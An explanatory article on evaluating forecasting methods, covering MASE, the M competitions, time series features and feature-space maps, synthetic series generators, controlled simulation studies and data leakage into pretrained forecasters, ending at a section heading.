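# Synthetic time series as forecasting benchmarks, and how well they cover the feature space of real data

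## Forecast comparisons, time series features and the feature space

A time series is a sequence of values in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales or the hourly load on a power grid. Forecasting means estimating its next values from the past ones. Methods range from rules that repeat the last value to large neural networks, and researchers usually rank them by running them all on the same collection of recorded series. Some researchers now add synthetic series, which a program draws from a random process, because the recorded collections may lack whole kinds of series. Kang, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2017), in *Visualising forecasting algorithm performance using time series instance spaces*, found the best-known collection of the time less diverse than they wanted and proposed a way to generate series that fill its gaps. Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019) followed with a faster generator in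 *GRATIS* (short for "generating time series"). Both papers describe each series with a list of numbers, which gives it a position relative to the others and so makes gaps identifiable, and both compare forecasting methods by the field's standard procedure.

### Scoring a forecast

To test a forecasting method, a researcher withholds the last few observations of a series, called the test data or holdout, and gives the method only the rest, called the training data. The method forecasts as many steps as the holdout contains (the forecast horizon), and the researcher compares the forecasts with the actual values. The holdout is needed because a flexible method can fit the training data closely and still forecast badly. For this reason, the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* rejects training errors as a guide to future errors. The researcher repeats the test on every series in the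 collection and averages the scores.

When a series is split only once into training and test data, one unusual stretch at the end can decide the result. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, describe the alternative, a "rolling origin", in which the researcher moves the split forward step by step and forecasts again each time. The large forecasting competitions keep the single split and rely on having many series.

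Information from the holdout can also leak into the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus pure noise. No method can beat repeating the last value on such a series. They separated the series into slow and fast components and forecast each one. When they separated the whole series before setting aside the holdout, the model's typical error (root mean squared error) was 3.12, apparently better than the 3.46 from repeating the last value. When they separated only the training part, the error was 5.65. Leakage can also affect the numerical descriptions introduced below, so anyone who uses them to choose a forecasting method must compute them from the training data alone.

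Averaging over a collection needs a score without units, since an error of 10 is trivial for a series in the thousands and ruinous for one near 1. Percentage errors look like the answer, but they divide by the observed value and break down when it is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, gave ordinary examples, among them the monthly stock returns of Disney and the sales of a lubricant, both of which contain exact zeros. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the average forecast error by the average error that a naive forecast makes on the training data:

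$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}|y_{n+j}-\hat{y}_{n+j}|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

Here *n* is the number of training observations, *h* the horizon, *y* an observed value and *ŷ* a forecast. The number *m* determines which naive forecast is used for comparison. When *m* = 1, it is the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value. When *m* is the length of the season (4 for quarterly data, 12 for monthly), it is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, so the forecast for next July is last July's value.

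Take an invented quarterly series with two years of training data and one year held back:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (training) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| Year 2 (training) | 12 | 24 | 32 | 20 |
| Year 3 (held back) | 15 | 27 | 38 | 23 |
| Forecast for year 3 | 14 | 28 | 35 | 22 |

The forecast misses by 1, 1, 3 and 1, an average of 1.5. On the training data, the seasonal naive forecast predicts year 2 from year 1 and misses by 2, 4, 2 and 4, an average of 3. The MASE is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The seasonal naive forecast for year 3 repeats year 2 and misses by 3, 3, 6 and 3, an average of 3.75, so its MASE is 3.75 / 3 = 1.25. The seasonal naive forecast's MASE can differ from 1 because the numerator comes from the holdout and the denominator from the training data.

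The choice of *m* changes the MASE a good deal. The training data change by 10 on average from one quarter to the next, so the same forecast scores 0.15 with *m* = 1 instead of 0.5. *Forecast Accuracy*, part of the documentation for the forecasting package Yohou, describes the seasonal period as a setting that defaults to 1. Two MASE values are comparable only if they were calculated with the same *m*.

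A MASE above 1 also does not indicate failure when the horizon is long. On the yearly series of the M3 competition (described below), Kang, Hyndman and Li found a median MASE of 2.267 for the plain naive forecast and 1.898 for the best of the nine standard methods they ran. These forecasts extend six years ahead, while the MASE denominator is based on one-year-ahead errors.

MASE can't be calculated if the training values never change, because its denominator is zero. If the level of a series jumps near the end, the training errors are no longer a fair basis for scaling the forecast errors. Because MASE averages absolute errors, it favors forecasts of the median, so for a product that sells nothing on most days, the best-scoring forecast may be a constant zero.

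Whichever error measure is used, a forecast comparison needs a sensible simple competitor. Hewamalage and colleagues reran Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, on a set of exchange rates that its developers had used as a test. The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, beat it at all four horizons, with an average absolute error of 0.192 against 0.279 at 96 days and 0.694 against 0.963 at 720 days. Another neural network, Informer, had been compared only with a non-seasonal statistical model on hourly electricity transformer data with strong daily and yearly cycles. A regression with terms for those cycles cut the average error from 0.435 to 0.297. The right competitor depended on the series, so a ranking of methods also depends on which series the collection contains.

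### The M competitions

The best-known collections come from the M competitions, organized by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. The organizers gave participants the training part of each series, collected their forecasts and scored them against the holdout. The counts below combine figures from *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) and *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), which both test new forecasting models on these data.

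| Competition | Results published | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | Total | Kind of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 181 | 203 | 617 | none | 1,001 | demography, industry, economics |
| M3 | 2000 | 645 | 756 | 1,428 | 174 | 3,003 | business, demography, finance, economics |
| M4 | 2018 | 23,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | demography, finance, industry, economics |

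M4's "other" column contains 4,227 daily, 414 hourly and 359 weekly series. Hourly series make up less than half a percent of the collection, so a method could fail on all of them with little effect on its average. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) divides M1 more finely, into two macroeconomic groups, three microeconomic groups, industry and demography.

The forecast horizon depends on the frequency of the data. According to *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), M4 participants forecast six years, eight quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours ahead. M1 and M3 used the same horizons for yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Many of the series are short. The shortest yearly series in M4 has 13 observations for training and six to forecast, while the longest daily series has 9,933 values in total.

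M1 became famous because simple methods often beat complicated ones. M4 helped to popularize global models, which learn from many series at once instead of fitting each separately. Leakage can affect these models on M3 and M4 because the series within each collection do not all cover the same dates, so the training data from one series can include months that are held back for testing in another.

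The collections are old but still in use. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) used M1, M3 and M4 to test pretrained forecasters, which are trained in advance on many series and then applied to new ones, and scored them with MASE. Two smaller collections also appear in work on synthetic series. One contains 1,311 tourism series. The other comes from a competition called NNGC1, and GRATIS used eleven of its series at each of five frequencies.

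### Features of a time series

A feature is any number computed from a series. In the simplest example in *Highly Comparative Feature-Based Time Series Classification*, the mean and variance represent the whole series, so a researcher can directly compare a series of 20 values with one of 2,000.

For forecasting, the most informative features tend to describe trend, season and noise. They start from a decomposition, which splits each observation into three parts:

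$$Y_t = T_t + S_t + R_t$$

*T* is the smooth trend, *S* the seasonal pattern, which repeats every year and sums to roughly zero, and *R* the remainder. The usual tool is STL, a procedure that estimates trend and season by repeated local smoothing. Hyndman, Kang and Smith-Miles (2016), in *Exploring time series collections used for forecast evaluation*, define two strengths from it:

$$\text{strength of trend} = 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R_t)}{\text{Var}(T_t+R_t)} \qquad \text{strength of seasonality} = 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R_t)}{\text{Var}(S_t+R_t)}$$

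The strengths of trend and seasonality are each calculated as 1 minus a ratio, which is the variance of the remainder divided by the variance of the remainder plus the trend or seasonal component. If the season adds nothing, the two variances are equal and the strength is 0. If the season varies much more than the remainder, the ratio is small and the strength is close to 1. The estimated components can overlap a little and push the result below 0, in which case GRATIS sets it to 0.

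An invented decomposition of eight quarters shows the arithmetic:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| Season | −6 | 2 | 8 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| Remainder | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Series | 45 | 52 | 59 | 50 | 47 | 58 | 65 | 52 |

The remainder has variance 1. Season plus remainder runs −5, 1, 7, −3, −7, 3, 9, −5, which has mean 0 and variance 248 / 8 = 31, so the strength of seasonality is 1 − 1/31, or about 0.97. Trend plus remainder has variance 6.25, so the strength of trend is 0.84. Shrinking the seasonal pattern to a tenth of its size reduces its variance to 0.3 and the strength of seasonality to 1 − 1/1.3, or about 0.23. Making the remainder ten times larger while keeping the original seasonal pattern gives the same value, because the measure depends only on the size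 of the seasonal pattern relative to the remainder.

When plotted, a series with a seasonal strength near 0.97 has the same shape every year, with peaks and troughs in the same quarters, and a reader could sketch next year's shape by eye. At 0.23, the ups and downs do not line up from year to year, and the seasonal pattern emerges only after averaging over many years. A series with a strong trend looks like a line that climbs, falls or bends smoothly with small fluctuations around it, while the fluctuations in a series with a weak trend hide any direction.

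The first autocorrelation measures how closely each value follows its immediate predecessor:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t-1}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

First-order autocorrelation is near 1 when a series drifts slowly, near 0 when neighboring values are unrelated, and negative when the series zigzags. For the eight quarters above it is 13.25 / 314, or about 0.04, despite the strong trend and seasonality. The quarterly swings are so large that one quarter's value is a poor guide to the next. The regularity appears only between values four quarters apart, so a single feature can easily miss structure that another detects.

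Spectral entropy measures how predictable a series is overall. Any series is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its spectral density *f*(λ) records how much of the variance each frequency λ contributes, scaled so that the total is 1. The entropy is

$$H = -\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\lambda)\,\log f(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

In pure noise all frequencies contribute equally and the integral equals log 2π, so dividing by log 2π gives pure noise a value of 1. A smooth trend or a clean cycle concentrates the variance in a few frequencies, which lowers the entropy, so series with low values tend to be easier to forecast.

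The 2017 instance-space work uses these four features plus the seasonal period and the Box-Cox parameter. The Box-Cox parameter identifies the power transformation that best evens out the size of a series' fluctuations. A value of 1 means that the series needs no transformation, and 0 means that taking logarithms works best.

GRATIS uses 26 features. Several are themselves short lists, so each series ends up with some forty numbers.

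| What they describe | The features |
|---|---|
| Basic structure | length; number of seasonal periods; the periods themselves; number of times one must take differences between successive values, and between successive seasons, before the series passes a test for stability |
| Memory | autocorrelations; partial autocorrelations; autocorrelations of the remainder; long-memory coefficient; two test statistics for random-walk behavior |
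| Shape | strength of trend; strength of seasonality; linearity; curvature; spikiness |
| Predictability | spectral entropy; nonlinearity |
| Change over time | stability (variance of the means of successive windows); lumpiness (variance of their variances); largest shift in mean, in variance and in the whole distribution |
| Bursts of volatility | four measures of whether large fluctuations follow large fluctuations |

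Kang, Hyndman and Li wanted features that could be compared across series of different lengths and units. They chose features that do not depend on the units and, apart from counts such as length, converge to a fixed value as a series grows. For instance, one standard test statistic for nonlinearity grows with the number of observations, so they divided it by that number.

Other studies use quite different sets of features. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (Li, Li and Kang, 2023) surveys methods that use features to pick or combine forecasts, and the studies it covers use between 9 and 127 features each. The Python package tsfresh computes thousands of features, while catch22 is a set of 22 selected from more than 7,000.

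No single set of features is best, because the right features depend on the data and the purpose. The mean, for example, is probably useless for choosing a forecasting method, and for a random walk it is not even well defined without further assumptions. But for someone monitoring many servers over the same period, the mean load identifies the overloaded machines. Two series that are close together under one feature set can therefore be far apart under another, and a given set will miss some differences altogether.

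### From features to a map

When the same features are computed for every series, their values can be used as coordinates in a feature space, with one dimension per feature. The invented quarterly series above has coordinates of 0.97 for seasonality, 0.84 for trend and 0.04 for autocorrelation. Six features give a six-dimensional space, and the GRATIS features give one with about forty dimensions. A collection of series forms a cloud of points in this space, with similar series close together. An empty region corresponds to a combination of properties that no series in the collection has.

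Researchers cannot plot a forty-dimensional space directly, so they project it onto a two-dimensional map, which the 2017 paper calls an instance space. That paper used principal component analysis. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues, in *Principal Component Analysis*, describe the components as linear combinations of the original variables that explain as much of the variance as possible. In practice, researchers first rescale the features so that those with wide ranges do not dominate. The horizontal coordinate of a series is then a weighted sum of its features, with the weights chosen to spread the series out as far as possible. The vertical coordinate is a second weighted sum, chosen in the same way but uncorrelated with the first.

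A two-dimensional map works well when features are correlated, as many are in the M3 data. Hyndman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between strength of trend and first autocorrelation, and of −0.87 between first autocorrelation and spectral entropy. For two features rescaled to equal variance, with correlation *r*, the first principal component keeps a share (1 + |*r*|)/2 of their combined variance. A single axis therefore retains about 92% of the combined variance of trend and first autocorrelation. The map loses more of the seasonal period and the Box-Cox parameter, which correlate only weakly with most of the other features.

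PCA preserves large distances best. Series that are far apart on the map are also far apart in feature space, but two series at the same point on the map can still differ sharply in a direction that the projection removes. The projection is also a fixed formula, so newly generated series can be added without moving the existing points.

GRATIS switched to t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. t-SNE converts the distance between each pair of series into a probability *p* that the two are neighbors. It then scatters the series as points on a plane, computes matching probabilities *q* from the distances there, and moves the points to make the total of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all pairs as small as it can. Separating two true neighbors (large *p*, small *q*) adds a lot to this total, while placing two dissimilar series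 fairly close together adds little. t-SNE therefore preserves neighborhoods, even when they lie along a curved surface that no weighted sum of the features could flatten.

However, the map's axes have no meaning, and neither the distance between clusters nor the size of a cluster is a reliable measure of anything. Adding new series normally means recomputing the map, so Kang, Hyndman and Li projected their generated series and the real ones together, with a separate map for each frequency.

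They switched to t-SNE, arguing that a linear method mainly keeps dissimilar series apart and does little to keep similar ones together, which becomes misleading with many features and nonlinear relationships. They support this with a pair of M3 maps colored by seasonal period and by spectral entropy, on which t-SNE separates the colors more cleanly. This compares two features on one collection by eye and doesn't measure how much information either map loses. The point about nonlinear relationships is sound, but t-SNE is weakest at showing how far apart regions are, which affects how much of the map looks empty. Coverage measured on one kind of map may therefore differ from coverage measured on the other.

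## The case for testing forecasting methods on generated series

The best forecasting method depends on the kind of series, and any real collection contains only some kinds. A program can generate any number of series of any kind, so researchers can use them to find out on which kinds each method works, including kinds missing from every real collection. Each step of this argument has some evidence behind it, but opponents can dispute each one.

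### The steps of the argument

Rankings change with the kind of series, even within one collection. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) compares seasonal naive with AutoETS, an exponential smoothing method that chooses its own form and revises its estimates of level, trend and season with each new observation. On samples of hourly M4 series with their full history, seasonal naive had the lower MASE, 1.195 against 1.603. On monthly M4 series, AutoETS had the lower MASE, 0.953 against 1.260. The choice of test data can also change which method looks best. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Roque and co-authors, which found that a researcher could have made 46% of the compared models look like the best available by picking four favorable test sets.

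An opponent can reply that some method may come close to the best on every kind of series. A forecaster could then use it everywhere and would gain little from knowing where other methods do better. The simulation study described below partly supports this reply, because two flexible methods did well under many of its conditions, though neither did well under all of them.

Kang and colleagues argue in GRATIS that large industry datasets are often fairly homogeneous. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) give the example of M5, the successor to M4, in *The future of forecasting competitions*. M5 covered the 2016 sales of ten US stores of one grocery chain, so its results need not hold for a Chinese grocer in the same year or for a fashion retailer. The next section covers measurements of how narrow real collections are. Someone could accept all of these measurements and still argue that a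 gap in a collection is harmless if series of the missing kind hardly ever occur.

A program can generate as many series as a test needs, but not every kind. The GRATIS generator draws random settings for each series, so every run yields new series, and it generated 1,000 monthly series of 200 values in 26 seconds on a laptop. Kang and colleagues restrict the range of these settings to keep the series realistic, and every generator misses some kinds of series, which its designers may not notice. For example, the 54 generator configurations that Sprangers and colleagues used produced hourly series with almost no daily cycle, although a daily cycle dominates real hourly data.

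The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a method which does well on generated series with certain properties will do well on real series with the same properties. This can fail if the real series differ in some way that nobody measured, or if the generator follows the same equations as one of the competing methods, which gives that method an advantage.

### Changing one condition at a time

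In a real collection, many properties vary together. M4's yearly series are short, have no seasonal pattern and come largely from economic sources, so a method that does badly on them may do so for any of these reasons. A researcher who generates the series can change one property and hold the others fixed.

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, used this to study when one global model for a whole dataset beats local models, one for each series. They generated data from five processes:

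| Process | How each new value arises |
|---|---|
| AR(3) | a weighted sum of the last three values, plus noise |
| SAR(1) | a multiple of the value one season earlier, plus noise; for most experiments, they fitted it to monthly counts of accidental deaths in the US |
| Chaotic logistic map | $y_t = \max(r\,y_{t-1}(1-y_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t/10,\ 0)$, which comes from models of population growth |
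| SETAR | one of several linear rules, depending on whether an earlier value lies above or below a threshold |
| Mackey-Glass | $y_{t+1} = y_t + \beta y_{t-\tau}/(1+y_{t-\tau}^n) - \gamma y_t$, which comes from a model of white blood cell counts |

Only the first two processes are linear. The local forecasters were autoregressive (AR) models and, for the matching processes, SAR and SETAR models. The global forecasters were a pooled regression (one AR model with shared weights for all series), a feed-forward neural network, a recurrent neural network, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

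For each process, the researchers set up four situations. In the first, they generated one long series. In the second, they cut the same data into many short series and kept the same final stretch as the test. In the third, they generated many longer series from a single process. In the fourth, they gave every series its own coefficients, so the series in a dataset no longer followed the same rule. They repeated each setup on 1,000 datasets to average out chance, or on 100 for the setups that needed the most computation.

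The table shows the average MASE for the AR(3) process. The number in brackets is how many past values the model uses. Values are comparable within a column but not across columns, because the MASE denominator changes with the training data.

| Forecaster | One series of 1,800 values | 100 series of 18 | 100 series of 180 | 100 series of 180, each with its own coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
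| AR(2), local | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| AR(3), local, the true form | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| AR(10), local | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Pooled regression (3), global | n/a | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Recurrent network (3), global | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| LightGBM (3), global | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

With 1,800 values in one series, the model with the true form was as accurate as any. With 18 values per series, it was less accurate than even AR(2), which has the wrong form but one fewer weight to estimate. AR(10) includes the true process as a special case, but it forecast very badly because 18 values are too few to estimate ten weights well. Pooled regression was the most accurate here because it estimated its three weights from all 100 series. When each series had its own coefficients, sharing the weights reduced accuracy, and the local models did better again,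 provided the series were long enough.

The nonlinear processes gave a similar result for the true model but a different one for its rivals. On a single SETAR series of 6,000 values, the SETAR model forecast best by a small margin. On 100 SETAR series of 240 values with differing coefficients, it was the worst, with a MASE of 0.51 against 0.45 for LightGBM and the recurrent network. On Mackey-Glass data, LightGBM had a MASE of 0.09 on the long single series, against 1.02 for the linear AR model, but when the coefficients differed, its MASE was 1.59 against 1.11 for the recurrent network. The researchers concluded that flexible global models are a sensible choice when series are short or varied and little is known about their patterns. They varied the length and number of series for only three of the processes, so their evidence on how much data each method needs does not cover SETAR or Mackey-Glass.

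Knowing the process also helped the researchers explain an odd result. On SAR(1) series with differing coefficients, the plain AR(3) model had a slightly lower percentage error than all the nonlinear global models, even though it has no access to the seasonal value on which the process depends. The researchers had drawn each seasonal coefficient at random between −0.5 and 0.5, so in some series the season hardly mattered. With real data they could only have guessed at the cause.

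Sprangers and colleagues applied the same idea to a single level shift, a sudden and lasting jump in a series. They generated panels of 300 monthly series, each with 144 values, from a standard linear seasonal process, then generated the same series again with a jump three times as large as their typical standard deviation. Seasonal naive, AutoETS and the neural network NHITS forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Since the two versions differ only in the jump, any change in a method's error comes from the jump.

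Such pairs are tricky to produce because a program draws its random numbers from one stream, so if switching on a jump uses a few draws, every later value of the series changes too. Sprangers and colleagues avoid this by assigning separate random streams to the base series and to each kind of disturbance before generation starts, whether or not the disturbance is switched on. They checked that the two versions were identical, bit for bit, up to the jump.

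Each method had its own weak spot:

- Seasonal naive was unaffected unless the jump fell within the last 12 months of training data. Suppose it came six months before the end. The forecasts for months 1 to 6 copy values from before the jump, and so do those for months 13 to 18, so 12 of the 18 forecasts are off by the full size of the jump.
- AutoETS paid a small price for any jump six or more months back, because it fits the whole history. It coped with a jump exactly six months back far better than the other two.
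- NHITS received only the last 18 months as input. Earlier jumps barely affected it, and jumps inside that window hurt it badly.

The researchers, who work for the company that develops the SynForecast software, say they expected these results. The experiment confirms what each method's design implies and measures how much accuracy is lost. It covers one size of jump in one kind of process, and NHITS's weakness depends on the input length the researchers chose.

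### Scoring against a known process

When a series is generated from a known process, a researcher can calculate the lowest expected error any forecast could achieve and see how much room a method has to improve. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the last one plus noise with variance 1. The best possible forecast one step ahead has an expected squared error of 1, because the new noise is unpredictable. Two steps ahead, the noise from both steps accumulates and the minimum is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. If two methods score 1.70 and 1.90 at two steps, the better one is within 4% of the minimum, so further work could improve it only slightly. On a real series, the researcher could conclude from the same scores only that one method is about 10% better than the other.

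*SynTSBench* (2025) builds its benchmark on this principle. It splits each generated series into a predictable and an unpredictable part and treats the unpredictable part as the lowest achievable error. For clean trends and cycles, this floor is zero. For imitations of network traffic and stock prices, the designers decide what counts as predictable (usually trend and season) and what does not (random events and noise). The floor is also the error of a forecaster who knows the process exactly. A real method must estimate the process from limited data, which can add a lot of error even for a model of the right form, as the 18-value series showed. A method's distance from the floor therefore reflects both its own weakness and the shortage of data.

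A known process also makes it possible to judge a forecast of the whole range of outcomes. A real series supplies only one outcome per date, which is little evidence of whether the stated probabilities were right. For a mixture autoregressive (MAR) model, the kind that GRATIS uses, the true distribution of the next value is a known weighted sum of normal curves. Suppose that the next value is equally likely to come from a normal curve with mean 0 or one with mean 10, and that both have variance 1. The overall mean is 5 and the variance is 1 + 50 − 25 = 26. A forecaster who predicts a single normal curve with mean 5 and variance 26 gets both exactly right, but gives a probability of about 30% to values between 3 and 7, where the true probability is about 0.1%. Comparing the forecast with the true curve reveals this mistake immediately, whereas detecting it from real outcomes would take many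 comparable dates.

Researchers can test the error measure itself when they know the true values. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, studied series with observations at uneven times, such as medical records. The usual mean squared error counts only the moments with observations, so a method that is accurate where observations are dense can beat one that is closer to the truth over the whole period. To show this, they needed to know the true values between observations, so they built two synthetic datasets with a known continuous curve and made two more by deleting values from complete real records. On these datasets, a measure that gives less weight to densely observed stretches came closer to the true overall error than the usual one did.

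### Rerunning a simulated system

Statistical generators produce series with chosen properties but do not model a real process. A simulator produces series by following the rules of a real system, and a researcher can change a rule and run it again. *ISOMORPH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for supply chains. It argues that recorded data is limited because even a cooperative company can supply only one history. The capacities, routes and ordering decisions that produced that history are hidden in the numbers, and nobody can replay it with, say, smaller trucks.

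ISOMORPH simulates a network with three sources, nine warehouses and one destination in the United States. Customers order 50 or 200 kinds of goods, depending on the version. The destination serves them from stock or records a backlog, and each location reorders up to a target level when its stock falls to a set threshold. The simulator packs the orders into containers and sends them along the shortest route. The researchers released 20 years of daily data, plus 33 runs of the 50-item version with altered settings for demand, inventory and transport.

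They then ran three pretrained forecasters (Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM) without further training, alongside three methods trained on the simulated data: ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the neural network PatchTST. The forecast targets were demand, backlog, the share of orders filled and the use of each transport link. Accuracy varied widely across these targets, and scaled errors on several of them were higher than on three common real test sets of electricity and weather data. The use of transport links was about as hard to forecast as one of those real sets. A user can also test how forecast accuracy changes as demand shocks grow stronger, which no fixed collection allows.

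The drawback is that every result depends on the simulator's rules. Zhang and colleagues' data reproduce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in demand grow larger as they pass up the supply chain, and its size falls within the range observed across real industries. Their simulator also obeys bookkeeping laws that prevent goods from appearing or vanishing, and these catch programming errors when a user adds new rules. They also compared their data with records from one real consumer-goods company, but describe this as a sanity check that doesn't validate the dynamics.

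### Leaked test data

Pretrained forecasters add a newer reason to generate test series, because their developers take training data from the same public archives that benchmark designers use. TimesFM's training corpus, for example, includes M4, so a good score on M4 may partly reflect series the model was trained on.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. The developers of Lag-Llama trained it on an Australian electricity demand dataset that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as unseen test data. Overlaps are hard to find because archives rename and rescale the same data. One electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third.

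Leakage can also be indirect, through other series that cover the test dates, as in M3 and M4. Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. The average error up to May 1 was about 190 points when the seven indices ran through 2020, and about 217 when they stopped in December 2019. After May 1, when the shock had passed, the two versions were equally accurate.

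It is less clear how much this inflates scores in practice. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared US rain gauges whose records are in the Chronos training files with nearby gauges whose records are not. After they adjusted for how hard each record is to forecast, the advantage on the training gauges was at most 5 to 6% of the model's loss, and the data were consistent with no advantage. When they planted copies of series in training data, a copy had a measurable effect only after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, and had none on Moirai after 320. Each day of these rainfall records appears about once in Chronos's training.

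This evidence covers one model family and one kind of data, and other evidence points the other way. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers retrained Moirai without the data that overlapped with a benchmark. The original model, trained with the overlapping data, scored better on most of the affected datasets. Leakage is common, but its effect ranges from negligible to substantial, and nobody can tell in advance how much it has affected a given score.

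New synthetic series avoid both kinds of leakage. A series generated today from a new random seed can't be in the training data of a model trained last year. It also isn't tied to real dates, so no shared event, such as a pandemic or a cold winter, links it to a series in that data.

The protection weakens when a model was trained on series from the same kind of generator. According to Sprangers and colleagues, generated series have a weight of 20% in TimesFM's training, Chronos's training data includes series from a generator called KernelSynth, and ForecastPFN and TempoPFN were trained only on generated series. A new KernelSynth series has values Chronos hasn't seen, but Chronos has already learned how these series tend to continue, so a test on that series favors it over methods that weren't trained on such data. A fair test therefore needs generators that none of the competing models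 were trained on, which requires developers to publish which generators they used.

The main alternative is to test only on data recorded after the models were trained. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends this and describes a benchmark that can update itself as new data arrive. Makridakis and colleagues point out that a live competition, in which participants forecast values that don't exist yet, makes leakage impossible and matches real forecasting exactly, but it takes more work and a long wait. New data can also differ from old data in difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall records from 2024 onward were easier for Chronos to forecast than records from 2010 to 2014, a difference about twice as large as the one they were trying to measure. A drop in accuracy on new data can therefore mean either that old scores were inflated or that the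 new data are harder. With generated series, a researcher can keep the difficulty constant.

### How often the conditions occur

The main objection is that a controlled test shows what happens under a condition but not how often that condition occurs. A company choosing one method for ten thousand products wants to know which will do best on average, and that depends on how common each condition is among its products.

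In the AR(3) results, pooled regression had a lower error than the local AR(3) model on 100 short series from one process (0.60 against 0.66), but a higher error on longer series with differing coefficients (0.86 against 0.76). In a benchmark that combines the two situations, pooled regression has the lower average error only if short, similar series make up more than five eighths of the datasets. The benchmark's designer chooses that share, so the overall winner on generated data depends partly on that choice.

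Makridakis and colleagues treat this as a general requirement for competitions, which need enough variety, in realistic proportions, for their findings to apply to other data. They also see a place for competitions on synthetic series, to identify the conditions under which a method performs well, such as the strength of the seasonality, the amount of noise or the presence of sudden breaks. The objection can therefore be answered by reading results on generated series condition by condition. A retailer with 18 months of sales for each of 100 similar products can look at the results for series like its own and ignore the overall average.

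Real collections have this problem too. The tiny share of hourly series in M4 reflects what the organizers could collect, not how many people need hourly forecasts, and average results over M4 depend on that mix.

Real and generated series can also be used together. Real series show how common each combination of features is, and generated series show how each method performs on that combination, even where there are too few real examples to tell. This works only to the extent that the chosen features capture what matters for forecasting. If a real collection has no series with a given combination of features, generated series can't show whether such series don't exist or whether nobody has collected them.

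## Where real test collections cluster

Several researchers have placed real collections on feature maps to see what kinds of series they contain. Hyndman and colleagues started with M3, noting in a 2016 talk that its business, demographic, financial and economic series have between 14 and 126 observations each. Every value is positive and the only seasonal series are quarterly and monthly, so M3 has no products that go unsold for days at a time and no weekly or daily cycles. They asked whether such a collection favors methods that suit these fields, lengths and frequencies, and how anyone could know that it covers the patterns a series can have.

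M3's features also vary together. Strength of trend rises with first autocorrelation and has a correlation of −0.76 with spectral entropy. Most of the series therefore lie along a band that runs from noisy series without a trend to smooth series with a strong one. Part of the space beside this band is necessarily almost empty, because a strong trend lowers entropy and hardly any series can have both a strong trend and an entropy near 1. Other parts could hold series. The invented quarterly series in the first section lies well off the band, with a trend strength of 0.84 and a first autocorrelation of 0.04.

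### Empty regions and crowded regions

Crowded regions of the map dominate a collection's average score. Researchers can correct for this by changing the weights, because they already have scores for the thinly filled regions. A collection gives no evidence about which method to use in an empty region, so researchers have to find or generate new series to fill it.

An invented example shows how crowding can decide a comparison. Suppose that 80% of the series lie in region A, where method X has the lower MASE by 0.05, and 20% lie in region B, where method Y has the lower MASE by 0.15:

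| | Share of series | MASE of X | MASE of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 80% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Region B | 20% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Average over all series | | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average with equal weight for each region | | 1.00 | 0.95 |

X wins the plain average by 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01. If both regions count equally, Y wins by 0.05. X wins the plain average only when region A holds more than 75% of the series, so Y would have won if the collection had included somewhat more series from region B. If the collection had no series from region B, X would win by 0.05, and no choice of weights could show that Y is better there.

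Weighting regions equally makes the average score less precise when a region holds few series. With 99 series in region A and one in region B, that one series gets half the weight. If scores vary equally in both regions, the standard error is about five times that of the plain average.

### Series that the selection rules kept out

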